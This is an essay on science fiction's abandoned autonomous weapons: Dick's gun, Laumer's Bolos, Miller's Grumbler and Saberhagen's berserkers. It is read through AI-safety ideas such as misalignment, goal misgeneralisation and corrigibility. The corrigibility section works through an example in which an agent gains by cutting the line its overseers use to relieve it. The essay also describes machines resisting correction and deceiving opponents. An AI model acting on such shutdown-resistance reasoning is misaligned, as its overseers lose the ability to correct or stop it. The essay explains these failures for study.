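# Fictional weapons that keep fighting after their makers are gone

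## What these stories are, and the ideas needed to read them

In Theodore Sturgeon's story "There Is No Defense", which the magazine *Astounding* published in February 1948, a spaceship called the Invader survives from an interstellar war that ended long ago. It is a doomsday machine still running its program to wipe out organic life. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers* entry lists the ship as a forerunner of the berserkers, the life-destroying automated warships that Fred Saberhagen introduced in 1963.

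The Invader is an early example of an abandoned weapon, a fictional weapon that chooses its own actions and continues its mission after losing contact with its makers, the people or species who built it and gave it that mission. Writers have since used the idea in magazine stories, novels, television episodes and video games. The isolation lasts from about a year to many thousands of years. The shorter cases belong with the longer ones because in both, the weapon is still pursuing a mission that no longer makes sense, and a correction either cannot reach it or has no effect.

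### Four conditions

A story is of this type if the weapon chooses its own actions, has lost contact with its makers, and still pursues its original mission even though that mission no longer serves what the makers wanted.

A land mine does not meet the first condition, even though it can kill decades after a war, when the soldiers who laid it are dead. According to an article in the magazine Lightspeed, a mine is not a robot because it has only a simple trigger, whereas a robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and then does it. Mines may still count as autonomous weapons, according to the same article, because they need no help after deployment. An abandoned weapon must also be able to make decisions, such as picking a target, going round an obstacle or treating a truce as a trick.

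Theme Ontology, an online catalogue of themes in fiction, describes an *autonomous weapons system* as a weapon intelligent enough to select targets and operate entirely on its own once someone has released it. It lists fifteen stories under this theme, including three episodes about abandoned weapons, "Infection" from *Babylon 5* and "Prototype" and "Dreadnought" from *Star Trek: Voyager*. Autonomy alone does not distinguish stories about weapons that outlast their makers, because the list also includes the shopping-centre security robots that go haywire overnight in *Chopping Mall* (1986) and Skynet, the defence computer of the *Terminator* films.

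An abandoned weapon, which has lost contact with its makers, is different from a lost superweapon. TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling conventions, has a page on the lost superweapon, an ancient device that characters in a fantasy or space adventure race to find. Whoever digs up a lost superweapon can use it, but someone who finds an abandoned weapon may activate it without being able to aim it.

The third condition rules out robot rebellions. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that gave English the word "robot", artificial workers rise against the humans who made them and kill nearly all of them. TV Tropes describes several versions of this story, including one in which the creations wipe out the elder civilisation and leave the rest of the galaxy to work out what happened. Abandoned weapons can leave the same ruins, and some do kill their own makers. These still count if the killing follows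 from their mission rather than from a rejection of it. The difference matters because it changes what the makers should have done. To prevent a rebellion, they needed to build a more loyal machine, or perhaps treat it better. If the weapon killed them while carrying out its orders, they needed to give it different orders.

The Mad Mind, from Arthur C. Clarke's "Against the Fall of Night" (also 1948), is harder to classify. It is a bodiless intelligence so destructive that it seems intolerant of matter itself, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists it with the Invader as a forerunner of the berserkers. But nobody gave it a mission to destroy, so it falls outside the type.

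Simple malfunction falls outside too, because the weapon must still be working competently toward its mission. Abandoned weapons are often damaged, and the damage may be what cut them off, but a damaged weapon can still meet this test. Theme Ontology's entry *autonomous weapon systems in society*, which covers stories about what such weapons would do to a society, notes that the theme does not automatically apply where the weapons "merely go haywire and kill everyone". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar but more precise line between an AI system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal and one that "breaks" or "acts randomly", and points out that the skilful failure can do much more harm.

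The last condition is that the mission does not serve its purpose. The war may have ended, the city the weapon guards may have been destroyed, as in Philip K. Dick's "The Gun", or the mission may have been badly defined from the start. A sentry gun that loses its radio link for a night and goes on guarding the right gate against the right enemy meets the first three conditions, but it doesn't make a story because its mission still serves its purpose.

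### The guard at the door

Most of the vocabulary for this gap comes from AI research, but a human example can illustrate it. A warehouse owner hires a guard and tells him to admit nobody. When the building catches fire one night, the guard keeps the fire brigade out.

The order is the goal as the guard applies it, that nobody comes in. The intent is what the owner wanted the order to achieve, which was to keep thieves away from the stock. The intent also includes limits that nobody mentioned. Firefighters could come in, and the order would no longer apply once the warehouse was empty.

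The specification is the explicit statement of the goal, here the two words "admit nobody", and it may leave out part of the intent. Engineers check a system against its specification, but this check doesn't show whether the specification left anything out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) treats defining a system's purpose and verifying that the system works as specified as two separate jobs. The guard would pass verification even though he turned the fire engines away, because he did exactly what the card on the wall told him to do.

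Real armies support a simple order with other rules that keep it from going wrong. Under the U.S. Army's field manual *Guard Duty* (1971), each guard promises to "quit my post only when properly relieved", and he stays there if no relief comes at the end of his shift. On its own, that rule would leave a guard stranded if his relief never came. But a guard in doubt can call the commander of the relief, the sergeant or corporal in charge of his shift. If there is a fire, he raises the alarm and helps direct the fire engines to it. The commanding officer must review the special orders for each post frequently to keep them current, and can give an order an end date. The manual also relies heavily on common sense, because nobody can foresee every situation. If the command structure disappears, the guard has no one to call, nobody updates the orders, and the relief never arrives. The only remaining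 safeguard is common sense, which a weapon may not have.

Soldiers can lose touch with their commanders, so armies send the purpose along with the order. The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* explains that an order should give subordinates enough detail to follow the plan without the commander, and enough freedom to use their own initiative. Orders do this through a short statement called the commander's intent. U.S. Army doctrine of 2012 likewise called for "disciplined initiative" within that intent. This does not always work. General Stephen Townsend, quoted by Joint Base Langley-Eustis on a later revision of the doctrine, conceded that many soldiers found the idea confusing or insincere. But a guard who knows that he is there to stop thieves has some chance of responding correctly to a fire.

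### When the goal is wrong

A system is misaligned when the goal it pursues differs from what its makers intended. The guard at the burning warehouse is misaligned, though he need not be wicked or even disobedient. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise says that test results showing misaligned behaviour do not mean that today's AI systems are conscious, evil or plotting against anyone.

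Writers on AI define "misaligned" slightly differently, and the difference matters for these stories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition, under which the system must in some sense know that it is causing harm against its developers' intent. It classes harm that results from missing information about the outside world as a mistake. The paper's example is an AI that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

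Many abandoned weapons keep fighting because nobody has told them that the war is over. Being misinformed in this way is different from having the wrong goal. Suppose a guard keeps the new owner of a warehouse out. If he opens the door when she shows him the deed of sale, he was mistaken about who owned the building. If he reads the deed, believes it and still bars the way, the problem is his goal, and more information will not help.

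### Why a weapon might resist correction

A corrigible system lets its makers correct it or shut it down, even when resisting would serve its current goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for such a system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault. Finally, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

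They also explain why a machine would lack this quality by default. Suppose a guard cares only that nobody gets through the door, and his employer telephones to say that auditors are coming and he should let them in. Agreeing would be a loss by the guard's only standard, so he has a reason not to answer the telephone, even if he understands that his employer never meant the rule to cover auditors. Likewise, a machine that learns its makers intended another goal will still give the switch a low rating, because it judges by the goal it already has.

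One possible way to stop the guard from resisting relief is to reward him for accepting it, but the paper proves that the right reward is hard to set. Suppose a full night on the post is worth 10 points to him, being relieved is worth 4, and the two are equally likely. If he does nothing, his expected score is 7. If he can cut the telephone wire, which takes 1 point off a night on the post but lowers the chance of relief to one in ten, his expected score rises to 8.5, so he cuts it. If relief is worth 20 instead, he has a reason to bring it about. Doing nothing gives him an expected 15, while staging a disturbance, which also takes 1 point off a night on the post, raises the chance of relief to nine in ten and his expected score to 18.9. He leaves things alone only when the two outcomes are worth about the same to him.

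Soares and colleagues explored balancing values in this way and found no scheme that met all their requirements. Ten years later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) judged that existing proposals still only partly met those requirements. Balancing removes some of the machine's reasons to resist shutdown, but it does not guarantee that the machine will be honest or that any machines it builds will accept shutdown.

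Even a fully corrigible weapon can become unstoppable if it loses contact. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels, so a corrigible weapon need not obey whoever is standing in front of it. The army manual has the same principle: a guard on post takes orders only from a handful of named officers. If those officers are dead, the guard may be entirely willing to stand down but have nobody left with the authority to tell him to.

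### Goals that are learned, and goals that change

So far the guard has been given his order in words, but he could also have learned the job by practice. Suppose that during his month of training everyone who came to the door was a thief, and his employer praised him each time he sent one away. He would have earned the same praise whether he had learned "keep thieves out" or "keep everyone out", and his employer couldn't have told which until the fire brigade arrived. If he turned the brigade away, that would be goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation because that goal matched the right one during training. Shah and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct, as it was here, since the employer praised only the right actions. One of their test programs kept gathering shields against monsters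 after the monsters were gone, much as an abandoned weapon keeps fighting.

Goal drift is the gradual departure of a system from the goal it was given. For example, a guard told to keep people out might let the baker in from the rain one night, then the baker's brother, and some years later be running a lodging house. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured drift in AI agents and warned that even a well-specified goal may shift when an agent works for long periods without human oversight. They also looked for early signs of a system coming to treat a means as an end, as when a guard who locks the door to protect the stock eventually cares only about the lock. Drift can also pass from one system to another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes newer AI agents that held their goals well under pressure but often took on the drift of weaker agents whose work they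 had been shown.

An abandoned weapon has the opposite problem, because its goal stays the same while the world changes. A weapon whose goal drifted far enough would no longer meet the third condition. Engineers generally want a machine's goal to stay stable over long periods, but that stability is also a drawback when the machine has the wrong order.

### Five questions

We can compare a gun in a dead city with a missile in a television episode by asking five questions: what did the makers order, what did they intend, how did the weapon lose contact with them, what could stop it, and how does the story end?

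The first two can be harder to establish than they look. Characters who find an abandoned weapon often have to infer the order from its behaviour, because everyone who could confirm it is long dead, and they may guess wrong. The intent can be even less clear. The makers may never have agreed on what they wanted, or they may have wanted something monstrous and been careless only about where it stopped.

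Contact can fail because the makers died, because of distance, or because of damage. The makers may also have deliberately left out the channel for a recall order, which is a command to stop or return that they send after releasing the weapon. An enemy who finds that channel can use it too, so makers who worry more about the enemy than about their own mistakes have a reason to omit it. Where the channel does exist, the weapon may still reject a genuine recall order as a forgery, because a weapon secured against false orders should reject any it can't verify.

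If recall fails, the characters can use force, argue with the weapon, or wait for it to run out of fuel or targets. The author chooses which of these works, so an ending is evidence of what the author found believable or satisfying, but only weak evidence of what would work on a real machine. In some stories nothing works, and the weapon is still running at the end.

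## Guards left at their posts: Philip K. Dick's "The Gun" and Keith Laumer's Bolo tanks

A guard is an easy weapon to abandon because, unlike a missile, its job doesn't end when it hits something, and it can stay at its post for as long as its power and parts last. Philip K. Dick, Walter M. Miller and Keith Laumer all wrote stories about such guards in the 1950s and 1960s. What happens to the people in these stories depends largely on whether the machine can recognise a friend and how old its information is.

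### A gun that fires at anything in the sky

In "The Gun", published in the magazine *Planet Stories* in September 1952, a spaceship's crew travel to a planet after seeing an atomic explosion there from their own solar system. The land has melted into slag and the air is poisonous. The captain has just decided to go home when an atomic shell hits the ship. A second shell almost destroys it, and the crew have to land for repairs.

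In Dick's *The Gun*, the crew at first assume that somebody shot at them. Nasha, the second-in-command, reasons that someone must have detected the ship, made a decision and aimed. She walks with Dorle, the navigator, and Tance, an archaeologist, to the ruined city where the shots came from. They find an enormous gun of steel and glass turning on a concrete base, with nobody operating it. Dorle tests what it detects by throwing a rock into the air. The barrel swings towards the rock at once, then returns to its slow circling when the rock lands. The gun ignores the three people standing next to it. Dorle concludes that it responds to anything that flies or moves above ground level.

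This explains why it fired at a harmless ship. The visitors have no weapons apart from Dorle's sidearm, but the gun can't detect this, and its firing rule doesn't depend on it. Dorle guesses that the enemy used to arrive by air, in projectiles of some kind. If so, shooting whatever was in the sky would have had the same effect as shooting the enemy, as long as only enemies flew over the city. After the war killed everybody, the next thing to fly over was a survey ship, and the same rule made it a target.

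News of the war's end would not have changed the gun's behavior, because its rule doesn't depend on a war. For the same reason, it is hard to say that the gun has any mistaken beliefs. It can pick a target, judge the distance and hit a moving ship with its first shot, which makes it one of the simpler abandoned weapons. It seems to notice people on the ground only once, when Tance accidentally puts a finger over one of its lenses and the barrel swings round and pauses above their heads before settling again.

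Nasha realises that the gun, which was built to fight things in the sky, has no defence against a person with a crowbar. Dorle compares it to the dragon of legend, whose armour doesn't cover its belly. The whole crew walk across the slag with hammers and crowbars. They smash the sights and gears, tear out the wiring, carry off the warheads and remove the firing pins.

### The treasure under the gun

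Dorle thinks of a dragon because the gun sits above a vault of treasure. Tance has found a steel cover beside the gun, with stairs leading down to a locked door. Dorle burns through the door with his sidearm, and the gun does nothing to stop him. The vault holds films, books, paintings, statues and jewelled crowns. A portrait of a smiling boy in blue sounds like Gainsborough's *The Blue Boy*, and an old winged statue with no head or arms sounds like the *Winged Victory of Samothrace*. The dead planet is almost certainly Earth, though the visitors have no way of knowing it. They have already found a stone marked "Franklin Apartments" and assumed this was the city's name.

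Dorle supposes that the makers hoped to come back for these things after they had lost everything else. The visitors want to take the collection home, study it and keep it safe, so they are about as close to rightful heirs as the makers could now have. But the gun will shoot them down as soon as they take off. Dorle remarks bitterly that the treasure will lie there until it rots, and that this serves its owners right. If Dorle is right that the makers meant to save the collection for people who would value it, the gun is about to defeat that purpose by following its order to shoot whatever flies.

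The crew blame the makers' outlook. Nasha suggests, before she has seen the gun, that these people "couldn't imagine anyone being friendly". In the vault, Dorle similarly says the makers were so sure everyone was an enemy that a gun firing at anyone who approached was the only protection they knew how to build.

The crew infers a lot from one machine. The crude firing rule might also come from crude detectors, or from a decision made in the last days of the war, when the makers had no aircraft of their own left to protect. Dorle thinks there must once have been hundreds of such guns, so this one may have been an ordinary part of the city's defences, and somebody may have put the vault beneath it because the site was already well defended. The visitors are also poor judges of a warlike species, since they find it hard to believe that a race would fight itself. Still, the makers planned carefully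 for attack and apparently made no arrangement for a friend to arrive by air, so the crew's explanation fits their preparations even if it is wrong about what they could imagine.

The ending shows how carefully the gun's builders planned. As the repaired ship leaves, a half-broken vane on the wrecked gun picks up the sound of its engines. A warning light comes on in the gun, and another underground a hundred miles away. A piece of the slag slides back and a line of carts drives out, loaded with cables, telescopic sights, relays, firing controls and tools. The last cart carries atomic warheads. The story ends while the carts are still on the road to the city.

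The crew wrecked only the part of the weapon they could see. They are flying home with the false belief, which Nasha has just voiced, that the gun won't be there to shoot them down when they fly back for the treasure. By then, what they know about the planet will be out of date, but they will have no reason to doubt it.

### A sentry that still has something to guard

Keith Laumer, a former U.S. Air Force officer and diplomat, wrote a series of stories about Bolos, gigantic tanks that become more intelligent and independent with each new model. Brown (2016) points out in *Who Guards the Guards?* that the early models can do only simple tasks without a person on board. One of these tasks is sentry duty, which a tank performs for about eighty years in Laumer's *The Night of the Trolls* (1963).

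The hero, an astronaut called Jackson, wakes in a suspended-animation tank under a space centre in Pennsylvania. A war destroyed civilisation while he slept. Outside he meets an unmanned Bolo, which a colleague named Mackenzie set to guard the site as the staff evacuated. The Bolo identifies authorised people by their electropass, a plastic disc that amplifies a signal unique to its owner's brain waves, but Jackson doesn't have his.

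He escapes by deceiving its heat sensors. He turns up his suit's insulation to hide his body heat, then lights a scrap of paper and lets the wind carry it off. The Bolo hesitates, then blasts the paper with anti-personnel slugs. Moments later a convoy of armed men pulls up at the fence, and the Bolo aims its heavier guns at them. The guns only rattle, because they have no ammunition. It tries to fire them again with the same result, puts them away and drives off as if it had dealt with the intruders.

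The tank is following a procedure without detecting that the procedure no longer does anything. It still works as a guard because the men at the fence, who serve a warlord called the Baron, don't know that its guns are empty. It has kept the Baron's scavengers out for twenty years.

Keeping them out turns out to be right. A starship, *Prometheus*, is still intact beneath the site, with four of its crew alive in suspended animation. The Baron is really Toby Mallon, another crew member, who woke twenty years before Jackson and wants to strip the ship and put the sleepers to work for him. By turning away everyone without a pass, the sentry is still doing what its makers wanted, long after they could check on it. This makes it a borderline example of the type, since it fails only with Jackson, one of the people whose ship it is protecting, and nearly kills him.

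When Jackson comes back with his electropass, the Bolo charges at him, stops twenty yards away and raises its guns over his head. It had not received the pass's signal at their first meeting. Its memory is good, although the magazine *Worlds of Tomorrow* introduced the story by saying that the machine "had forgotten it had friends". A pass like this is hard to misuse. Mallon has kept a box of the crew's duplicates for years, but he still needs a living crew member to use one. However, the machine cannot tell a friend who has lost his pass from an enemy.

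Mallon has a second Bolo outside his palace. Its last commander, Don Banner, ordered it to fire on anyone who came within fifty yards. He exempted members of the *Prometheus* crew but deliberately left Mallon off the list. Mallon evidently killed Banner, but the order remained in force. Ever since, Mallon has posed as the master of a machine he can't approach. Human bones lie in the grass around it, and mice nest in its wheels.

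This Bolo does have an off switch. Mallon chains Jackson to an electric cable, threatens to kill a hostage and sends Jackson across the grass. Jackson climbs in and presses a large white key marked Cancel, and Banner's order disappears from the screen. The key has worked all along, but only someone the machine already accepted could get close enough to press it. It also works when that person is acting under threat, so Jackson ends up giving the tank to Mallon, the man Banner wanted to keep out.

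Mallon then drives his Bolo to the space centre to break in. Jackson reaches the old sentry first, finds Mackenzie's mummified body at the controls, cancels the automatic responses and takes over. The sentry's fixed routine had been enough to keep scavengers away, but Jackson needs a plan to beat another Bolo without heavy guns. He has already removed a fuse from Mallon's Bolo to disable its infrared sensors, and now he shoots out its searchlight, leaving Mallon with only radar to guide him. Jackson backs slowly across the field, and Mallon follows him and drives into an open missile silo.

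Events have left Jackson behind too. MPorcius' *Three 1960s Bolo stories by Keith Laumer* (2019), a blog review, notes that both this story and Laumer's first Bolo story, "Combat Unit", are about someone who wakes after a long time in a changed world. Jackson wakes thinking that he has been under for perhaps a week or two and that his wife will be worried. Then he sees dust nearly an inch thick, a guard's skeleton and a collapsed fence. In his own garden he finds his wife's grave marker, dated 1992, about twelve years after he last saw her. An elm he planted as a sapling grew large enough to crush part of the house when it fell. From clues like these he works out that he has slept for nearly eighty years, and the true figure is seventy-eight.

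### A tank that doesn't know the war is over

In Laumer's "The Last Command", a Bolo wakes into a changed world and doesn't adjust to it. *Analog* published the story in January 1967, according to Author Wars' bibliographic page *The Last Command*. Short SF Reviews' *The Last Command by Keith Laumer* dates the story to 1962 but also gives the 1967 magazine date.

In MPorcius's summary of the plot, an engineer, Pete Reynolds, is blasting rock on the planet New Devon to clear ground for a spaceport. The local government hasn't checked its records, so nobody has told him that the authorities buried military equipment there after the last war. His explosions wake a Bolo under 200 metres of rock. It digs its way up, wrecking a highway overpass, and heads for a city a few kilometres away. It has no ammunition and moves at about two miles an hour, but it stands forty-five feet high and its armour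 is intact. The planet's defence force can't stop it.

Laumer tells parts of the story in the voice of the Bolo, which believes it is still fighting a war that ended seventy years ago. Damaged and disoriented, it finds the city near the place where it woke and takes it for an enemy fortress, a reasonable mistake for a combat machine that assumes the war is still going on.

The Bolo acts on facts that were true when it last had contact but are now false. Its reasoning may be sound at every step, and its goal may be exactly the one its makers gave it. By the standard of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, the result would be a mistake rather than misalignment.

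Being cut off makes this hard to correct. The army shells the Bolo because it is marching on a city, and a machine that thinks it is at war will probably take the shelling as proof. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the war is still on, and assumes that an enemy city would certainly fire on it but a peaceful one would do so only one time in a hundred. After the shelling, its odds rise to 9,900 to 1. But the one-in-a-hundred figure is far too low, because almost any city would fire on an unidentified tank coming straight for it. The shelling is therefore very weak evidence that the war is still on.

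Allowing for the passage of time would help much more. If a war has a one in ten chance of ending in any given year, the chance that it is still going after seventy years is about 1 in 1,600. A machine that started from that figure and made the same mistake about the shelling would still think peace about sixteen times as likely as war. It could estimate the elapsed time without a working clock, because enemy weapons left this Bolo dangerously radioactive and radioactive material decays at a known rate. Caesium-137, a common product of nuclear explosions, falls to about a fifth of its original amount in seventy years. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that a machine can stay fully loyal and still become less sure each year that its orders apply. A simpler remedy is to have the orders lapse after a set time, as international law already requires of some mines.

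Neither safeguard stops the Bolo in the story. Its old commander is still alive at ninety, and it might recognise him if he can get close enough. Although the radiation makes this a suicide mission, he goes, and the Bolo stops for him.

His success is good evidence that the Bolo's loyalty is sound. The Bolo has a target in front of it and nothing on the planet can hurt it, yet it gives way to the man with the authority to call it off, which makes it corrigible in the last section's sense. His success is weaker evidence about the machine's beliefs, because a soldier can obey an order to halt while still thinking that the enemy is just ahead. A corrigible machine doesn't have to understand why it is wrong, as long as the right person can reach it and it can tell that he is genuine. Only one such person is left on New Devon, and if he had died at eighty-nine, the city would have had no way to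 stop an equally loyal Bolo.

In Laumer's "A Relic of War", which *Analog* published in 1969, the Bolo evidently knows that its war is over. According to MPorcius, the townspeople call it Bobby, and it has sat in their square for a century, chatting about its service. It has the same kind of loyalty as the tank on New Devon and is no danger to the town. A government technician arrives to deactivate it, and his transmitter's signal wakes an enemy war robot that has lain dormant in the jungle since its side lost the battle. Both machines are a century out of date as weapons, but only the robot is still fighting the war, and it attacks at once. Bobby defeats it and receives a medal, and then the technician shuts Bobby down.

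### A machine that can't recognise its programmer

Recognition saves the city on New Devon, but it fails in Walter M. Miller's "I Made You", which *Astounding* published in March 1954. Schlock Value's review *I Made You* (2018) describes a war machine called Grumbler that patrols a fixed area of the Moon. Damage has broken the part that tells friends from enemies, so Grumbler treats everything as an enemy and has attacked the team that came to repair it. The only survivor is Sawyer, the man who programmed Grumbler, and he is hiding in a cave with his oxygen running out.

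Miller tells the story from the machine's point of view, and Sawyer barely matters to it. It keeps watch on the cave because it has little else to do. Its programming keeps it in its territory by making it feel pain whenever it tries to leave. It runs on sunlight, and the two-week lunar night has just begun.

When a rescue party comes within radio range, Sawyer suggests that they destroy the reserve power supplies scattered around the area to starve the machine. Grumbler overhears. It knows the maximum range listed for its main weapon in its operating manual, and that the rescuers will rely on that figure, but it has since found a way to shoot further without losing accuracy. The party stops at what should be a safe distance, and Grumbler kills them from several miles away. Sawyer comes out of the cave and shouts the words of the title, and Grumbler kills him too.

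Grumbler has other faults besides the broken identifier, but it hasn't simply gone haywire, because it still fights skilfully, using what it hears and exploiting what its opponents don't know. It isn't out of contact either, since its programmer is close by and it can hear him on the radio. The Bolo on New Devon has the wrong date but can still recognise its commander. Grumbler would shoot at Sawyer even if it had current news of the war, because nothing he tells it can make it count him as a friend.

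Damage has left Grumbler attacking whatever comes within reach, which is much the same rule that the makers of Dick's gun built into it on purpose. Anyone who met either machine would have trouble telling whether its designers had intended this. The people on the Moon also make an error like that of Dick's crew, who assume that the gun is finished. The rescuers know how Grumbler worked when its manual was written, and they die because it has changed since.

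Schlock Value quotes the critic David Samuelson, who calls "I Made You" a "sorcerer's apprentice" story, after the tale of a magician's assistant who starts a spell and can't stop it. The comparison fits Sawyer's helplessness, but he is more competent than the apprentice, who never learned the words to end the spell. Sawyer came to the Moon to carry out a repair and couldn't get near enough to begin.

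The deaths in "I Made You" happened because the identifier failed and the machine's designers had given it no safe way to behave without one. If Grumbler had held its fire whenever its identifier stopped working, the repair team would have lived. But then an enemy could have disarmed it by breaking the identifier, so a designer who expects a war has a reason to choose the setting that killed Sawyer. Because the fault is so narrow and technical, the story shouldn't be read as an attack on machines in general. Miller was an engineer who had flown in the Second World War, and Samuelson (1976), in *The Lost Canticles of Walter M. Miller, Jr*, calls him an "unashamed technophile".

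### Duty or warning?

Readers disagree about the point of "The Last Command." According to Short SF Reviews, *The World Turned Upside Down*, an anthology that reprints the story, presents it as a portrait of the veteran and of a soldier's sense of duty, and its editors even find the machines somewhat sympathetic. This surprised the reviewer, who had read the story as a warning about leaving intelligent weapons lying around after a war.

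Much in Laumer's work supports the editors' view. MPorcius finds that Laumer often writes about an old veteran called back to duty, and wonders whether he felt that he or other veterans deserved more recognition. "The Last Command" fits this view. The old man and the Bolo served in the same war, the town has forgotten both, and each returns to duty without hesitating. Because the Bolo narrates part of the story, readers learn that it means well, while the people in its path see only an attack.

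The plot supports the warning, since an obedient and brave machine nearly destroys a city for no reason and a man dies stopping it. Brown, a retired reserve officer, accepts both readings. He thinks the story shows that giving a machine power over life and death is dangerous and that courage can prevail. It moved him as a teenager, and more so after he had retired from the military himself.

The two readings are closer than they look, because the qualities the editors admire also make the Bolo dangerous. According to Brown, the Bolos' makers programmed them with the classic military virtues of honour, camaraderie, bravery and dedication. A less dedicated machine would have stayed under its 200 metres of rock. None of these virtues would prompt a soldier to ask whether the war was over, and human soldiers don't usually need to ask, because someone tells them. Brown doubts that anyone will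 ever build a machine as loyal and wise as a Bolo, but the one on New Devon is loyal without being wise, since it doesn't stop to find out what year it is.

The warning also applies to the people. Someone on New Devon had recorded where the old weapons were, and the government could have checked that record before Reynolds set off his first charge.

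## The berserkers, which were ordered to destroy all life

Fred Saberhagen's berserkers wipe out whole planets because their order is to destroy anything alive. The Bolo on New Devon marches on a city because it thinks a war is still going on, but news of peace would make no difference to the berserkers.

Saberhagen (1977) recalled in *The Berserker Story* that he invented the berserkers in a hurry in early summer 1962, while writing a story about a working checkers computer made from just a game board, a few small boxes and some coloured beads. He was well into the story before he noticed that he hadn't thought about the villain, which his hero was due to destroy on the second-to-last page. So he typed a new opening paragraph about a vast, lifeless fortress that its long-dead masters had set to kill everything that lived.

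The editor Frederik Pohl bought the story and told Saberhagen that he liked the ship better than the checkers. He printed it in the magazine *If* in January 1963 as "Fortress Ship". The story earned $50. Pohl pressed for more berserkers, and the series ran until 2005. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Saberhagen, Fred* calls the first story roughly told but memorable, and finds that later volumes weakened the premise.

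In a second account, *The Berserker Series* (1980), Saberhagen wrote that he felt he had recognized the machine more than invented it. Either way, he had written down the order to destroy all life before he worked out who gave it or why. Later books gave reasons, though not always the same ones.

### A fixed goal and random tactics

Saberhagen's *Without a Thought* (1963), which he later reprinted under that title, opens with two human ships holding a berserker in place half a light year from the nearest sun. The berserker is nearly as wide as New Jersey, and earlier opponents have blown holes in it the size of Manhattan. It has already turned the surface of one colonised planet into dust and steam. It can't jump towards the next colonies while the two ships stay close, but the men need a third ship to have any hope of winning an attack, and that ship is still hours away.

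The machine's basic command is to destroy every living thing it meets. Its makers, whom the story calls warlords and gamesmen, built it as a "random factor" to release in enemy territory, where it would do whatever damage it could. The humans think its battle plan comes from atoms decaying in a block of radioactive material deep inside it. Since nobody can predict when a given atom will decay, an enemy who understood every circuit still couldn't work out the machine's next move.

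Acting at random is a sound tactic up to a point. A goalkeeper who always dives left becomes easy to beat, so he should vary his dives at random. But a striker in front of an empty net gains nothing by tossing a coin over whether to shoot. The berserker has a similarly easy chance early in the story, when it disables one of the two pilots, but it holds back. Saberhagen leaves open whether the pilot's precautions fooled the berserker or whether it would give up almost any advantage to stay unpredictable.

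The berserker's randomness affects only its methods. The humans can't tell whether it will attack, withdraw, talk or wait for hours, but they never doubt that it is trying to destroy all life.

The berserker disables the pilot, Del Murray, with a mind weapon that builds up slowly, lasts about two hours and then must stay off for about as long. While it is on, no human or electronic brain in its path can plan or predict, and the victim doesn't notice that anything is wrong. Del has prepared by having his pet Newton, an alien animal like a large dog with an ape's arms, strap him into his chair and work the ship's controls in a sequence that Newton has memorised. Newton releases him only when he recites a passage that is too long for anyone under the weapon's influence to finish and that ends with the last words of the Gettysburg Address. Del tries it too early, gets as far as "Four score and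 seven" and loses his place.

So Del has arranged to lose command of his ship and regain it only after a check that he is fit to command. Nothing in the story suggests that the warlords arranged anything similar for themselves.

The berserker then proposes a game by radio, a simplified version of checkers, and promises not to kill Del right away if he plays well enough. The commander of the other ship guesses that the berserker wants to watch Del's play while it turns up the mind weapon, and that it will attack once it is sure the weapon is working. Del could teach Newton to copy the best move from a card for each position, but Newton would then play perfectly from the start and always answer the same position in the same way, whereas a person makes mistakes and improves.

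### How boxes of beads learn to play

Del solves this with a couple of hundred small boxes. The lid of each shows one possible position, with an arrow in a different colour for each move Newton could make. Each box holds six beads of each colour. Newton finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead without looking and makes the move of that colour. He leaves the bead out until the game ends. If he lost, he throws away every bead he used, and otherwise he puts them back.

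A simple example is a box with two moves, blue, which always leads to a draw, and orange, which always loses. At first six of the twelve beads are orange, so Newton blunders half the time. Each loss removes an orange bead. After three losses, three of the remaining nine are orange and he blunders one time in three. After five losses he blunders one time in seven, and after six, which takes about 21 games on average, he can't make the mistake again. To an observer, Newton appears to start badly, experiment and improve, although neither he nor the boxes understand checkers.

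Matthew Scroggs (2018), in *MENACE in fiction*, praises Saberhagen for explaining a real machine-learning method correctly, but Del's scoring has a weakness. Suppose that the blue move is good but leads to a second box, which holds six good beads and six bad ones. Each time Newton draws a bad bead from the second box, the game is lost, and both that bead and a blue bead from the first box are removed. By the time the last bad bead is gone, the last blue one is gone too, and the first box is empty.

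The original machine reduced this problem with rewards. Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, built it from 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses, and called it MENACE. He removed a bead from each box it had used in a game if it lost, but added one if it drew and three if it won. By its twentieth game it was drawing consistently. Michie then tried to trap it with unsound moves, which worked until it learned to deal with them. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

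Martin Gardner described MENACE in his *Scientific American* column in March 1962, a few months before Saberhagen wrote his story. The column, *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*, includes a smaller game with three pawns a side that needs only 24 boxes. Gardner's boxes played it perfectly after 36 games, 11 of them losses. After each loss, he removed only the bead for the last move, so that good opening moves weren't penalized for later blunders.

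Saberhagen very probably read this column. Gardner says that matchboxes could learn checkers on a very small board but that even the smallest version of chess is far beyond them. After the battle, Del remarks that he is glad the berserker didn't want to play chess. Gardner also describes computers that use decaying atoms to make random choices, so that they are unpredictable even in principle, and the berserker picks its tactics the same way. He also mentions the mathematician Norbert Wiener's fear that game-playing machines might push humanity into a suicidal war. But neither of Saberhagen's two accounts names the column, and Del says only that the basic idea is a couple of centuries old.

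The trick works because the berserker checks for a working mind by testing whether its opponent improves at a game, and the boxes can improve without a mind. Improvement had presumably been a good sign of a working brain in every opponent it had met before. The berserker keeps adjusting its weapon and raising the power while the boxes go on improving, until every game ends in a draw. The third ship arrives five minutes late, and the three ships together destroy the berserker.

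### The Builders and the Red Race

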